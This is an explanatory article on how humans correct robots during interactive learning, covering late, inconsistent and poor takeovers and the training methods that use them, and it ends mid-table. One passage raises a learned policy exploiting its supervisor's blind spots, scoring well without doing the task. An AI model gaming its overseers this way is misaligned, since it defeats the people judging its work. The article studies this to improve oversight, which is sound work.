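# What Imperfect Human Correction of Robots Shows About Human Oversight of Learned Systems

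## How people correct a robot while it learns

In interactive robot learning, a person watches a robot work, takes control when it goes wrong, and hands control back once the trouble is over. Software then uses the record to improve the robot's controller. Engineers turned to this method because a controller trained once, on a fixed set of demonstrations, tends to fail in situations the demonstrations did not contain. Large robot models now learn this way too. In *π∗0.6*, the company Physical Intelligence (2025) describes a model that learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections people gave by remote control, and that can fold laundry in real homes and make espresso.

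People who correct a robot sometimes step in late, judge the same scene differently on different occasions, make clumsy corrections, and get tired. Since the robot learns from what they do, their faults can end up in its behaviour. The same can happen when people supervise other learned systems, such as chatbots, but it is easier to trace a fault back to the person with a robot.

### The correction loop

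In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm has to push a peg into a hole of matching shape, using camera images and with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The arm's learned controller, called its policy, takes in what the robot observes at every instant and outputs what the robot does next, here a small movement of the gripper. The supervisor sits beside the arm holding a 3D mouse, a knob that steers the gripper when pushed or twisted.

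Suppose a robot arm, controlled by a learned policy, is lowering a peg into a hole. The peg catches on the rim, and the arm keeps pressing. The supervisor moves a mouse to take control of the arm from the policy, which is called the takeover. The supervisor then makes corrective actions, lifting the peg, straightening it and bringing it back over the hole, and hands control back to the policy. Everything from the takeover to the handing back is one intervention. Throughout, the software records what the cameras showed at each step, which way the gripper moved, and whether the person or the policy moved it. It then trains a new policy on the enlarged record and installs it on the arm. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that repeats this process in rounds, with the robot working under one policy while the software trains the next. The supervisors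 had less to do in each round.

A supervisor decides when to take over, what to do while in control, and whether the task has succeeded. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) writes the first two decisions as separate functions. The function g gives the probability that the supervisor is in control, given the most recent part of the run, and π_h gives the action the supervisor then chooses. The robot takes the supervisor's action with probability g and the policy's action with probability 1 − g.

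People often judge what counts as success before training starts. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL. A person first steers the arm through the task and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these examples then labels every later attempt as a success or failure from the camera images. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that in other systems the supervisor indicates success directly.

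A supervisor can get any of these decisions wrong while getting the others right. They may see at once that the peg has jammed but free it badly. In *RLIF*, Luo and colleagues simulated supervisors that were good at judging whether the robot was doing well but had a poor policy for doing the task. Skilled supervisors can also intervene too late, and in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), the supervisor sometimes took control when it was no longer possible to prevent a crash. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that pressing the button late to hand back control extends the intervention into situations that the policy already handles. A supervisor may also misjudge success, because a peg leaning in the mouth of the hole can look, from one camera, as if it has gone in.

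### Copying the corrections

The oldest way to use a correction is to have the robot copy it. In imitation learning, a policy is trained to do what a person did in the same situation. In the simplest form, the person demonstrates the whole task several times and never intervenes. But the demonstrations show only the situations a competent person encounters. Someone good at inserting pegs seldom jams one, so the demonstrations include few jammed pegs. If the policy makes a small error that tilts the peg, the camera image no longer resembles anything in the demonstrations, so the next movement is worse and the arm drifts further off.

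*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how errors can compound when a policy learns only by copying demonstrations. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the policy departs from the supervisor's choice with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrations cover. After its first slip, the policy may go wrong at every remaining step, so the expected extra penalty can reach the order of T²ε. At an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound is 10 for a 100-step task and 40 for a 200-step task. Robots may fare worse because a gripper's movements vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that copying without interaction can then compound error exponentially in the length of the task, though sufficiently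 varied demonstrations avoid this in some settings.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which lets the policy make mistakes and then collects the supervisor's corrections. The software trains a first policy on demonstrations and runs it. The supervisor then gives the right action for each situation the policy reached. The software adds these answers to the old data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a floating track. More laps by a human driver did not improve a policy that only copied, because the laps all looked alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, and one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

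If ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself brings about, the policy's total cost exceeds the supervisor's by at most uTε. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the supervisor takes over afterwards. This bound grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. The proof starts with a run that the supervisor controls throughout, then hands the policy one more step at a time. Each added step changes the cost only if the policy and the supervisor would have acted differently, which happens with probability ε, and the change is then at most u. With u equal to 1, the bound for the 100-step task is 0.1.

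The bound depends heavily on the supervisor. If the supervisor can bring the task back on course within a few steps, u stays small. If one bad movement sends the peg under the table, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain copying disappears. The bound also measures the policy against the supervisor's own performance, so a policy that perfectly copies someone who jams one peg in five still satisfies it. In *RLIF*, Luo and colleagues object that methods of this family assume near-optimal interventions and have no way to do better than the person who intervenes.

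The original DAgger is also awkward for people to use. The supervisor has to name the right action while the policy, or a weighted random choice between policy and supervisor, controls the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds. A driver whose steering takes effect only some of the time perceives a lag, overcorrects, and gives the policy worse actions to learn from. In their "human-gated" version, supervisors take over when they see the machine enter an unsafe state and keep sole control until it is safe again. Only their actions during these periods are added to the training data. On a test car, the supervisor took over by turning the wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. In simulated driving, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying, measured by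 collisions and road departures. They note in a footnote that the method does not suit tasks where the supervisor cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

Many robotics groups still use HG-DAgger, usually with some filtering of the corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies it to several robots that share one policy, copies only stretches in which the person supplied every action, and discards the start of each intervention. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) keeps corrections only from episodes that ended in success, so misjudging whether an episode succeeded also changes which actions the policy copies. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the supervisor can return the robot to any point in the previous five seconds and start the correction there, before the error has grown.

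### Penalising what led to the takeover

A takeover also gives information about what the policy was doing just before it. If the supervisor grabbed the mouse, something was probably wrong with the way the arm was moving, however clumsily the supervisor then freed the peg. Liu and colleagues train their policy to copy its own successful stretches as well as the person's, but their software gives no weight to the 15 robot actions before each takeover. They chose 15 because their operator took two seconds on average to react. If an operator took four seconds, about half of the bad actions would stay in the data.

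*RLIF* goes further and uses reinforcement learning to penalize takeovers. In reinforcement learning, the software assigns each step a number, called a reward, and trains the policy to increase the expected total reward. Luo and colleagues give −1 to the step immediately before a takeover and 0 to every other step. The policy improves by behaving in ways that cause fewer takeovers, so no one has to specify what a good insertion looks like.

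Penalising only the step before a takeover would teach the policy little if the mistake had begun earlier, when the gripper first tilted the peg. A second learned function, the critic, therefore estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation. Training pushes the critic's estimate for each step towards the reward at that step plus the next step's estimate multiplied by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, the step before the takeover has a value of −1, the step before that −0.9, and the one before that −0.81, if the same events always follow. The penalty thus lowers the value of earlier steps too, though by less the further back they are, and the policy learns to prefer actions with higher estimates.

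This scheme no longer needs the corrective action to be good, but it depends heavily on when people intervene. Luo and colleagues explicitly assume that people intervene more often when the policy acts badly. A supervisor who takes over out of boredom, or who never notices one particular kind of bad insertion, gives the critic a misleading training signal about what is bad.

### Treating the intervention as experience

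Training can also treat the steps of an intervention the same way as the robot's own, as HIL-SERL does. Each step is recorded as the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed, whether the person or the policy was steering. The reward comes from the success classifier and is positive when the peg is in and zero otherwise. From many such records, the critic learns that a straight peg above the hole tends to lead to reward and that a tilted peg against the rim does not. The policy does not have to copy the supervisor's movements. If the supervisor reached the hole by a slow detour and the critic gives a direct path a higher value, training favours the direct path. Luo and colleagues report robots that ended up faster than people steering by hand.

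The records are kept in a replay buffer, a store from which the software repeatedly draws steps at random, long after they happened. HIL-SERL has two buffers. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other collects what happens during training. Steps from an intervention go into both, while the policy's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its contents from each buffer, so at least half of every batch is human steering, and the software keeps training on any poor corrections the supervisor made.

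A poor correction does less direct harm here than when a robot simply copies people, because the critic can learn from the outcome that the correction was poor. Learning depends more on judging success correctly. Luo and colleagues say that their success classifiers generally exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on test images, and that they collected more examples where the classifiers made errors. They also warn against long interventions that repeatedly complete the task, because these make the critic's estimates too high, especially early in training. This is probably because the reward arrives whether or not the policy could have finished the task alone.

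Working systems often combine these uses. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, give a reward of +10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover, so errors in timing a takeover and errors in judging success both affect the same critic.

### What to ask about the supervisor's errors

Three questions follow. The first is how a supervisor's errors enter training and whether they average out. Random errors, which are unrelated to the situation, average out over many examples, but systematic errors, which recur in the same kind of situation, do not. The second is whether a policy comes to exploit its supervisor, meaning that it scores well because of the person's habit or blind spot instead of by doing the task. "Exploit" here implies no intention. The third is whether training methods can make a policy robust to supervisors who are late, inconsistent or wrong.

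Robots are useful for studying human oversight, partly because they leave a detailed record. Liu and colleagues counted 15 actions in two seconds, or about one entry every seventh of a second. Each entry is marked with who was in control, so a researcher can find the moment of a takeover and see what the robot was doing just before it. Success at a physical task can also often be checked without relying on the supervisor's interventions. A success classifier is only partly independent, since people chose its examples, but whether a peg is in its hole does not depend on what the supervisor thought. After HIL-SERL's policies had fitted a memory card, a drive and a cable to a computer motherboard, Luo and colleagues switched the computer on, and it booted.

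## Two studies that measured when and how well people intervene

Methods that penalise takeovers depend on people stepping in at the right moment, and methods that copy corrections depend on people steering well. In 2026, two research groups measured how well real people do both. Zhang and colleagues asked supervisors to mark when they would take over from a failing robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded people supervising a simulated arm while it learned.

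### Marking the same failure five times

Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos in which π0, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, failed at one of 52 manipulation tasks. Two supervisors watched each video five times and, each time, marked when they would have taken over. Each video was the same at every viewing, so any difference among a supervisor's five marks for it came from the supervisor.

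Over half of the marks differed by more than 10 frames, which is a third of a second in videos running at 30 frames a second. One of the two supervisors was much less consistent than the other. Of that person's marks, 39 per cent differed by 20 to 50 frames (about 0.7 to 1.7 seconds) and another 13 per cent by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds).

A robot can take several actions in that time. Zhang and colleagues do not give a control rate, but the robot that Liu and colleagues trained took 15 actions in two seconds. At that rate, 10 frames is two or three actions, 20 to 50 frames is 5 to 13, and 100 frames is 25. A training method that penalises the step just before a takeover would therefore penalise quite different movements for the same failure, depending on when the supervisor reacted.

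The test measures the two people's consistency but not their delay, because someone who always reacted exactly two seconds after the mistake would have made five identical marks.

Marking a video also differs from supervising a live robot. Every video ended in failure, so the supervisors knew that something would go wrong, and from the second viewing on they knew what. This probably made their marks more consistent than live takeovers would be. On the other hand, they had no robot to protect, so a careless mark had no consequences. Zhang and colleagues mention fatigue as one reason for inconsistent takeovers but did not measure it. The test shows that differences of several seconds occur, but with only two people it provides little evidence of how common they are.

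### Scoring people against a trained policy

Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight participants, all familiar with steering robots remotely, each supervise a simulated arm on three pick-and-place or assembly tasks while HIL-SERL trained its policy. Participants watched one camera view of the whole scene and one close to the gripper, and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

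To have a standard for judging the takeovers and corrections, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a reference policy and a critic for each task. The only reward came at success, and each step of delay reduced its value, so the critic's estimate rises as the arm gets closer to finishing. If success is d steps away, the value is about γ^d, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the value is about 0.61 at 50 steps from success and 0.37 at 100 steps.

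The researchers write V\*(s) for the value of a situation s, and Q\*(s, a) for the value of taking action a in s and following the reference policy afterwards. These values can be estimated because the reference policy can practise in a simulator for as long as it needs. But the critic is learned, so its estimates may be wrong for situations that the reference policy seldom met, including some that people got into by handling the task in their own way.

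### People react to lost progress

Researchers often test training methods on simulated supervisors, which are commonly designed to take over when the robot's current action is bad. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether people behave this way by dividing the value of the robot's action by the value of the best action in the same situation. The ratio was nearly the same at steps where people intervened and steps where they didn't, so the quality of a single action hardly predicted an intervention.

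Recent progress, measured as the current value minus the value k steps earlier, V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}), predicted takeovers better. This difference was lower before takeovers than elsewhere, for every participant and every task. People tended to take over after the value had levelled off or dropped. In the peg example, the supervisor would grab the mouse only after the arm had pressed against the rim for a while without result, not when the gripper first tilted the peg. Researchers call this timing non-Markovian because it depends on recent history as well as the present situation and action.

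This is a problem for RLIF, because if people wait until progress has stopped to intervene, the step it penalises may be no worse than the steps around it.

There are two reasons for caution. A single action moves the gripper only slightly, so a learned critic may miss the resulting change in distance to success. The participants may also have been watching for stalled progress from the start. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that people intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or "making insufficient progress". If participants were told to intervene on that basis, the finding partly reflects their instructions.

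### The corrections are often poor

After taking control, people steered less well than the reference policy. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the estimated number of steps to success after that action by the number after the best available action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Actions averaged 3.16 during interventions and 1.91 in human demonstrations.

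A few clumsy movements near the end of a task can push up the average of 3.16, because the ratios become large when success is close. An action that adds four steps scores 3 if the best action would have finished the task in two steps, but only 1.04 if it would have finished in 100. The average therefore does not mean that a typical intervention tripled the length of the whole task.

The researchers also scored each intervention as a whole, by how many steps closer to success the arm got per step of human steering. A score of 1 means the person made progress about as fast as the reference policy would. If a person steers for 20 steps and brings the arm from 60 steps away from success to 50, the score is 0.5. Of the interventions, 83 per cent scored below 1, and 30 per cent scored below zero, meaning the arm was further from success when the person handed back control than when they took over.

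A person's correction could still be useful if it were better than what the robot was about to do. Teegavarapu and colleagues used the critic to compare the two actions, and the human action had the higher value in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. The low end of that range is barely better than chance. The participants already knew how to steer robots, and the researchers had simplified the controls to three directions of movement plus opening and closing the gripper. People without that experience, using full controls, might well do worse.

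The people and the robot also seem to have solved the tasks differently. In the situations where people had intervened, the critic rated the actions the fully trained policy would take at least as highly as the human ones. Both people and policies succeeded in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of attempts, so Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that they had settled on different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A supervisor cannot see the policy's whole plan and may pull the arm towards a different one. A policy that copied such corrections would be trained on conflicting actions for the same situation.

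The evidence for different strategies is weaker than the evidence for poor steering. People who followed the robot's own strategy more slowly would also get lower values, because the critic discounts delay, and similar success rates do not rule out this explanation.

### A simulated supervisor built from the data

Experiments with real people are slow, so researchers want a simulated supervisor that behaves like one. Teegavarapu and colleagues built theirs from the progress measure. At every step the software compares the current value with the value k steps earlier. If the change is below a threshold δ, the simulated supervisor intervenes with probability α, and otherwise with probability β. In symbols:

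g = α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and g = β otherwise.

The researchers tried every k from 1 to 32 and thresholds δ between −0.5 and 0.5. The pair that best predicted people's interventions was k = 9 and δ = −0.158, and they used it for all tasks and participants.

Because the threshold is negative, the fitted model mainly describes people reacting to setbacks, although the researchers describe people as stepping in when progress stalls. An arm that stands still keeps the same value, so its change is zero, which is above the threshold. To cross the threshold, the value has to fall by more than 0.158 within nine steps. For an arm 50 steps from success, such a fall takes it to about 80 steps away.

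The progress model predicts individual interventions better than the alternatives, but still poorly. On human data, it caught 61 per cent of the steps at which people intervened, but only 17.5 per cent of its predicted interventions were right. A model based on the quality of the current action caught 45 per cent, and 11 per cent of its predicted interventions were right. Random guessing at the rate people intervened scored 8 per cent on both measures. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the data for choosing the settings and the data for this test as held out, so it is unclear whether the two sets were separate. If they overlapped, the result for the progress model is too favourable.

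The researchers then tested whether training methods rank in the same order under the simulated supervisor as under real people. Four participants each supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, which gave 48 runs. The methods were two versions of Q-OIL, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL, RLIF, and a method that combines reinforcement learning with copying. The researchers ranked the six by final success rate, repeated the experiment with the simulated supervisor, and compared the two orders.

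They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The progress model reached 1.0, meaning the two rankings were identical. If two neighbouring methods had swapped places, the correlation would have been 0.94.

Two random orderings of six methods have a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly, so the agreement is unlikely to be pure luck. But it is less impressive than it looks, because each method had only eight runs with real people and two of the methods are versions of the same algorithm. Two others, HIL-SERL and RLIF, failed to learn within the allowed steps, and their order could easily change in another eight runs. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences, so the simulated success rates could be far from the real ones.

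The researchers tuned k and δ to predict interventions and did not use the ranking of methods, so the test is not circular. But it does not show that the model would work for a different robot, a longer task or people with less experience, because the tuning data came from the same collection of simulated tasks as the ranking.

The ranking of the training methods changed with other simulated supervisors. HIL-SERL did better when the supervisor intervened at random, while HG-DAgger did better when the supervisor responded to the quality of single actions. A researcher who picks an unrealistic simulated supervisor can therefore pick the wrong training method.

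### The robot's record changes its supervisor

Both studies so far examined how people respond to what the robot is doing now. People may also respond to how well it has done before. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that was supposed to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 placements and could push the arm by hand towards another hole. The researchers told the participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the arm followed a script, and everyone received the full payment.

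The arm headed for the right hole in 75 per cent of trials for half of the participants and in 25 per cent for the other half. The researchers also varied the arm's path. A predictable arm took a short, efficient route. A legible arm exaggerated its movement towards the target so that an observer could tell early where it was going. An illegible arm started towards a hole it was not going to use. Ten people supervised the arm in each of the six combinations of accuracy and path.

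Wang and colleagues found that people corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one when the motion was predictable or legible. They had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. With legible motion, people corrected the competent robot after 13.6 seconds on average, with 16 per cent of its planned path remaining, and the incompetent one after 14.8 seconds, with 4 per cent remaining. The researchers suggest that people expect a lot from a competent robot and react to any sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

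People also corrected the competent robot unnecessarily more often than the incompetent one. They interrupted 9.8 per cent of the trials in which the competent robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0 per cent for the incompetent robot. The standard deviation for the competent robot was 17 percentage points, well above the average, so a few participants probably made most of these corrections. Unnecessary corrections may also explain part of the difference in timing, because the average times include them.

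The result on missed corrections is doubtful. Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the incompetent robot's impending failures and 2.8 per cent of the competent robot's, but these rates do not fit the number of corrections they report. Thirty people supervised the incompetent robot in 1,920 trials, of which 1,440 were heading for failure. If they missed 11.3 per cent of the failures and needlessly corrected 2.0 per cent of the 480 successes, they would have made about 1,287 corrections, but the reported number is 1,411. Swapping the two missed-correction rates gives an expected number of 1,409. For the competent robot, the swap lowers the expected number from 608 to 567, which is closer to the reported 539.

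The two rates therefore appear to be swapped. If so, people missed more failures by the competent robot, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. Until someone checks the original data, the study does not establish which robot people watch more carefully.

The researchers acknowledge a statistical weakness in the timing result. They treated about 1,950 corrections as independent, although each participant supplied many of them, so the differences look more certain than they are.

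Two of the experimenters later used corrections from this study to examine what leads up to a takeover. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained a value function on the assumption that the robot's behaviour becomes steadily less acceptable to the person before a takeover. A second network used the last ten seconds of these values to predict how soon the person would step in. With the best settings, its average error over 876 corrections was about 0.9 seconds. Its predictions became worse when Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the values.

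This fits the idea that people respond to how well things have been going over time. But most takeovers came between about 11 and 17 seconds into a trial, so any quantity that changes steadily would help the network estimate how much time had passed. Wang and Fitzgerald also used only trials in which the person stepped in, so their predictions cover when people intervene, not whether they do. The number of participants is 120 in their paper but 60 in the original, and the difference is unexplained.

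### Three supervisors with different experience

People also differ in how much they intervene. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) compared three supervisors with different amounts of experience steering robots. Each supervised a real robot arm as it hung mugs on a rack, in three rounds of 25 attempts, with the policy retrained after each round.

In the first round, one person steered for 34.6 per cent of the time and the other two for 16.1 and 16.4 per cent. Over all three rounds, the shares were 19.9, 11.8 and 14.7 per cent. These overall shares include the first round, so they understate how much changed after it. If the rounds lasted about equally long, the three people steered for about 13, 10 and 14 per cent of the time in the second and third rounds, so the first person no longer intervened much more than the others.

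The study does not show why, because the policy improved between rounds but the supervisor may also have learned when the robot could manage alone. The share of time spent steering also does not show who was right. The person who steered most may have been overcautious, or may have seen problems that the others missed. Ai and colleagues measured only active steering, so the figures leave out the time people spent watching.

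### Which errors average out

The differences between one person's marks on the same video look mostly random, so reactions earlier and later than the person's average partly cancel out over many takeovers. But because people can seldom react before anything looks wrong, the average delay remains however many takeovers the software collects.

Intervening only after the robot has lost progress is also a systematic error. A policy may have a wasteful habit that never stops the task, such as taking a long detour to the hole. If people step in only after a setback, nobody interrupts the detour, and a policy that learns only from takeovers isn't trained to drop it. A blocked view can cause similar errors, because the view is blocked again whenever the gripper is in the same place. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a blocked view made people take over late or wrongly on a task in which a robot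 had to plug in a USB connector.

One person tends to prefer the same strategy consistently, but preferences may differ between people. A policy that learns from one supervisor who always grasps from the left becomes biased toward the left. Adding supervisors who grasp from the right removes that bias but gives the policy conflicting examples, and averaging the two grasps may produce a movement that fails.

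The effect of competence may be harder to deal with, because the robot's competence changes during training. If Wang and colleagues are right about timing, people will tolerate a movement early in training and interrupt the same movement later, once they expect better. Software that trains on old and new records together would then learn from two different standards. People also change with practice, and participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

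The random share of the poor steering is the hardest to estimate. Participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study differed in how often they improved on the robot's action, which suggests that some errors are specific to the person. To separate these errors from random ones, researchers would have to put the same person in the same situation several times, as Zhang and colleagues did with their videos. This should be possible for steering too, because a simulator can restart a robot arm from exactly the same position.

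## Late takeovers in simulated driving

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Xiru Zhu, David Meger and Gregory Dudek tested how a supervisor's delay affects a policy, using a simulated walking figure and three simulated driving tasks. They expect supervisors to be late because people get distracted, small errors become visible only after they add up, and a supervisor who trusts a policy may wait to see whether it recovers.

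### A threshold for taking over

Zhu, Meger and Dudek model the supervisor as someone who keeps a running total of recent errors. Each action a in a situation s has a cost c\*(s, a) in the supervisor's judgement. The supervisor takes over at step t when the total over a window of recent steps exceeds a threshold α:

Σ c\*(s_i, a_i) > α, summed from i = t − w to t.

An attentive supervisor has a low threshold α and steps in after small errors, while a distracted or trusting supervisor has a higher α and lets more errors build up. A single severe error can exceed the threshold, so even a tolerant supervisor reacts quickly to some mistakes.

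Suppose a car starts drifting out of its lane at step 20, each step of drift adds 0.1 to the total, and w is 30. If α is 1.4, the total exceeds α after 15 steps of drift, and the supervisor takes over at step 35. If α is 2.9, this takes 30 steps, and the supervisor takes over at step 50. If α is 4, the supervisor never takes over, because the window holds only 31 steps and the total cannot rise above 3.1. A tolerant supervisor might therefore never correct a mild, steady error.

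As in Teegavarapu and colleagues' progress model, the timing of a takeover in the threshold model depends on recent history as well as the current action. But the threshold model treats distraction as a kind of tolerance, which is only partly realistic because someone who looks away for two seconds misses large errors as well as small ones. The threshold model also has no fixed reaction time, so a severe error always brings an immediate takeover.

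### The same mistake with an earlier and a later takeover

In HG-DAgger, the policy copies only what the supervisor did while in control. If the car starts to drift at step 20 and the supervisor takes over at step 35, the copied data begin with the car partly out of its lane. A later takeover, at step 50, means they begin with the car further out, perhaps at the edge of the road. Either way, the data don't include the right action for step 20. On the way back from the edge, the car passes through some of the positions it drifted through before the takeover, but it is now pointing towards the lane, so the data still don't show how to steer from those positions when the car is heading outwards.

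Late corrections therefore mostly teach a robot how to get out of trouble. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which copying the supervisor fails completely. A robot can go left or right at a fork, and going left leads to trouble. Whenever it goes left, the supervisor takes over and shows the way out. A policy that always goes left and then follows the supervisor's route exactly makes no copying errors, yet it needs a takeover every time. Going right would avoid the trouble, but nothing in the copied data favors it.

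Spencer and colleagues saw a milder form of this with a real one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions from 223 steps of human driving, fewer than the 311 their method needed, but the car it trained weaved from side to side. After 24 rounds, its steering scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for their method and 0.0114 for the human driver. They attribute the weaving to a training set made up largely of abrupt recoveries.

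Spencer and colleagues' method, EIL, also learns from periods when nobody intervenes. It assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the robot's behaviour stops being good enough. In the car experiments, the software labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad and all earlier ones as good. It then trained a score to separate the two groups, while also training the policy to copy the corrections. They chose 15 because the car planned 15 steps ahead, a span they expected to be much longer than the supervisor's reaction time.

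In the drifting example, if the takeover comes at step 35, this rule correctly marks steps 20 to 34 as bad. If it comes at step 50, the rule marks steps 35 to 49 as bad but steps 20 to 34 as good, so the policy learns that it was right to start drifting. Liu and colleagues' fixed window has the same weakness.

When the step just before the takeover gets a penalty of 1, as in RLIF, the critic passes that penalty back to earlier steps, so no window is needed. With a discount factor of 0.97 and a takeover at step 35, the penalty falls on step 34 and reaches step 20 as 0.97^14, or about 0.65. With a takeover at step 50, it reaches step 20 as 0.97^29, or about 0.41. The mistake is still penalized, but the longer delay reduces the penalty by more than a third.

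The penalty can also fall on a correct action. Suppose the policy starts to correct the drift at step 47, but the supervisor has already decided to take over and does so at step 50. The corrective steering at step 49 then gets the full penalty of 1, more than twice the penalty on the original mistake. If the takeover would have come whatever the policy did at that point, the critic learns that steering back makes no difference. To learn that it does, the critic needs runs in which the supervisor let the policy finish its recovery.

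One possible remedy is to ask an expert afterwards what the policy should have done in the steps before the takeover. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a test of this idea in the driving simulator CARLA, where a driving program served as the expert and collisions triggered the takeovers. The researchers used the program to generate a plan from each situation shortly before a takeover, then predicted whether the plan would end in a collision. They predicted collisions for 43.2 per cent of the situations from the last 20 frames and 29.6 per cent of those from the last 40, compared with 0.47 per cent after takeovers.

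By these numbers, the collision rate for the earlier half of the 40 frames would be about 16 per cent if every frame contributed equally. The expert's advice was much safer in those earlier frames. The researchers name late intervention as one likely cause of the unsafe plans, along with the limited range of plans available to the program and differences between how the program and the policy drive.

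### Equal amounts of data with different delays

Zhu, Meger and Dudek used a simulated humanoid, a two-legged figure that has to move without falling, to measure the effect of delay alone. It is too hard for a person to control, so a well-trained policy acted as the supervisor. Software added up the squared differences between the learner's actions and those this expert would have taken, and triggered a takeover when the total passed a threshold. The researchers collected three equal-sized sets of expert data, with low, average and high delay, and trained a policy on each with HG-DAgger.

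Reward fell from 4,165 with low delay to 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. Terminations, meaning runs that ended early, rose from 2.14 to 4.33 and then roughly tripled the low-delay value, to 6.69, with high delay. The researchers do not give a unit for terminations. The values may be percentages or counts, but they cannot be fractions of runs, as in the driving results, because they are above 1.

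This is the clearest evidence that late takeovers do harm, because the expert's skill and the amount of data stayed the same. The result probably understates the harm from human lateness, since a person who takes over late also has to steer out of a harder situation. But the researchers report that with more interventions, every method they tried came close to the expert on this task. Delay here increased the amount of data the policy needed but did not permanently limit its performance.

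### Working out which steps were at fault

In the researchers' own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the supervisor labels each takeover afterwards from 1 to 4 by how bad the situation had become. A 1 means the policy had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly. A 2 means a serious mistake, such as one that would have led to a crash within 10 steps. A 3 means the run would have ended without immediate action, and a 4 means the car had already crashed or the takeover came too late to save it. Because the labels describe severity, the supervisor does not have to remember how many seconds passed.

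The software treats the label as the supervisor's threshold α and uses it to compare stretches of driving. If a supervisor with a threshold of 3 took over, the errors in the preceding window must add up to more than 3. If another stretch passed without a takeover at a threshold of 2, its errors add up to at most 2, so the first stretch must have been worse. The comparison is inconclusive if the uninterrupted stretch had the higher threshold, because a tolerant supervisor may have let worse driving pass than an attentive one stopped.

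From many such comparisons, the software learns a cost for each action. If the estimated costs in two stretches add up to C₁ and C₂, the model gives the probability that the first is worse as

P = e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂).

For totals of 3 and 1, this is about 0.88. Training adjusts the costs until the known comparisons become likely.

A single comparison does not show which step in the window was at fault. Over many comparisons, training keeps the cost of harmless actions low because they also occur in many stretches without a takeover. Drifting occurs mostly before takeovers, so training gradually assigns it a higher cost. In the drifting example, the window before a takeover at step 50 reaches back to step 20, so the first step of the drift can be assigned part of that cost. If the drift had begun ten steps earlier, its start would have fallen outside the window.

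LfDI also learns costs from the supervisor's own driving. It adds random noise to a corrective action and trains the estimated cost to match the size of the noise. It then trains the policy to copy the supervisor where the supervisor drove, and to choose low-cost actions everywhere. Training on cost penalizes the policy for starting to drift, even though nobody demonstrated the right action at that moment.

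### Results on the highway

Real people supervised the driving tasks, which involved controlling a car's steering and acceleration. In the highway task, the car had 500 steps to travel as far as possible along a four-lane road with traffic. A run ended early if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. Delays occurred naturally, either because the supervisor did not react in time or because the supervisor saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would correct it.

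| Training method | Distance | Share of runs that ended early | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 0.34 | 2.23 |
| LfDI without extra unsupervised runs | 833 | 0.50 | 2.29 |
| LfDI with imprecise delay labels | 706 | 0.58 | 2.20 |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 0.85 | 2.34 |
| Costs from noise and human comparisons | 513 | 0.83 | 2.30 |
| Costs from noise alone | 381 | 0.84 | 2.18 |
| EIL | 130 | 1.00 | 2.77 |

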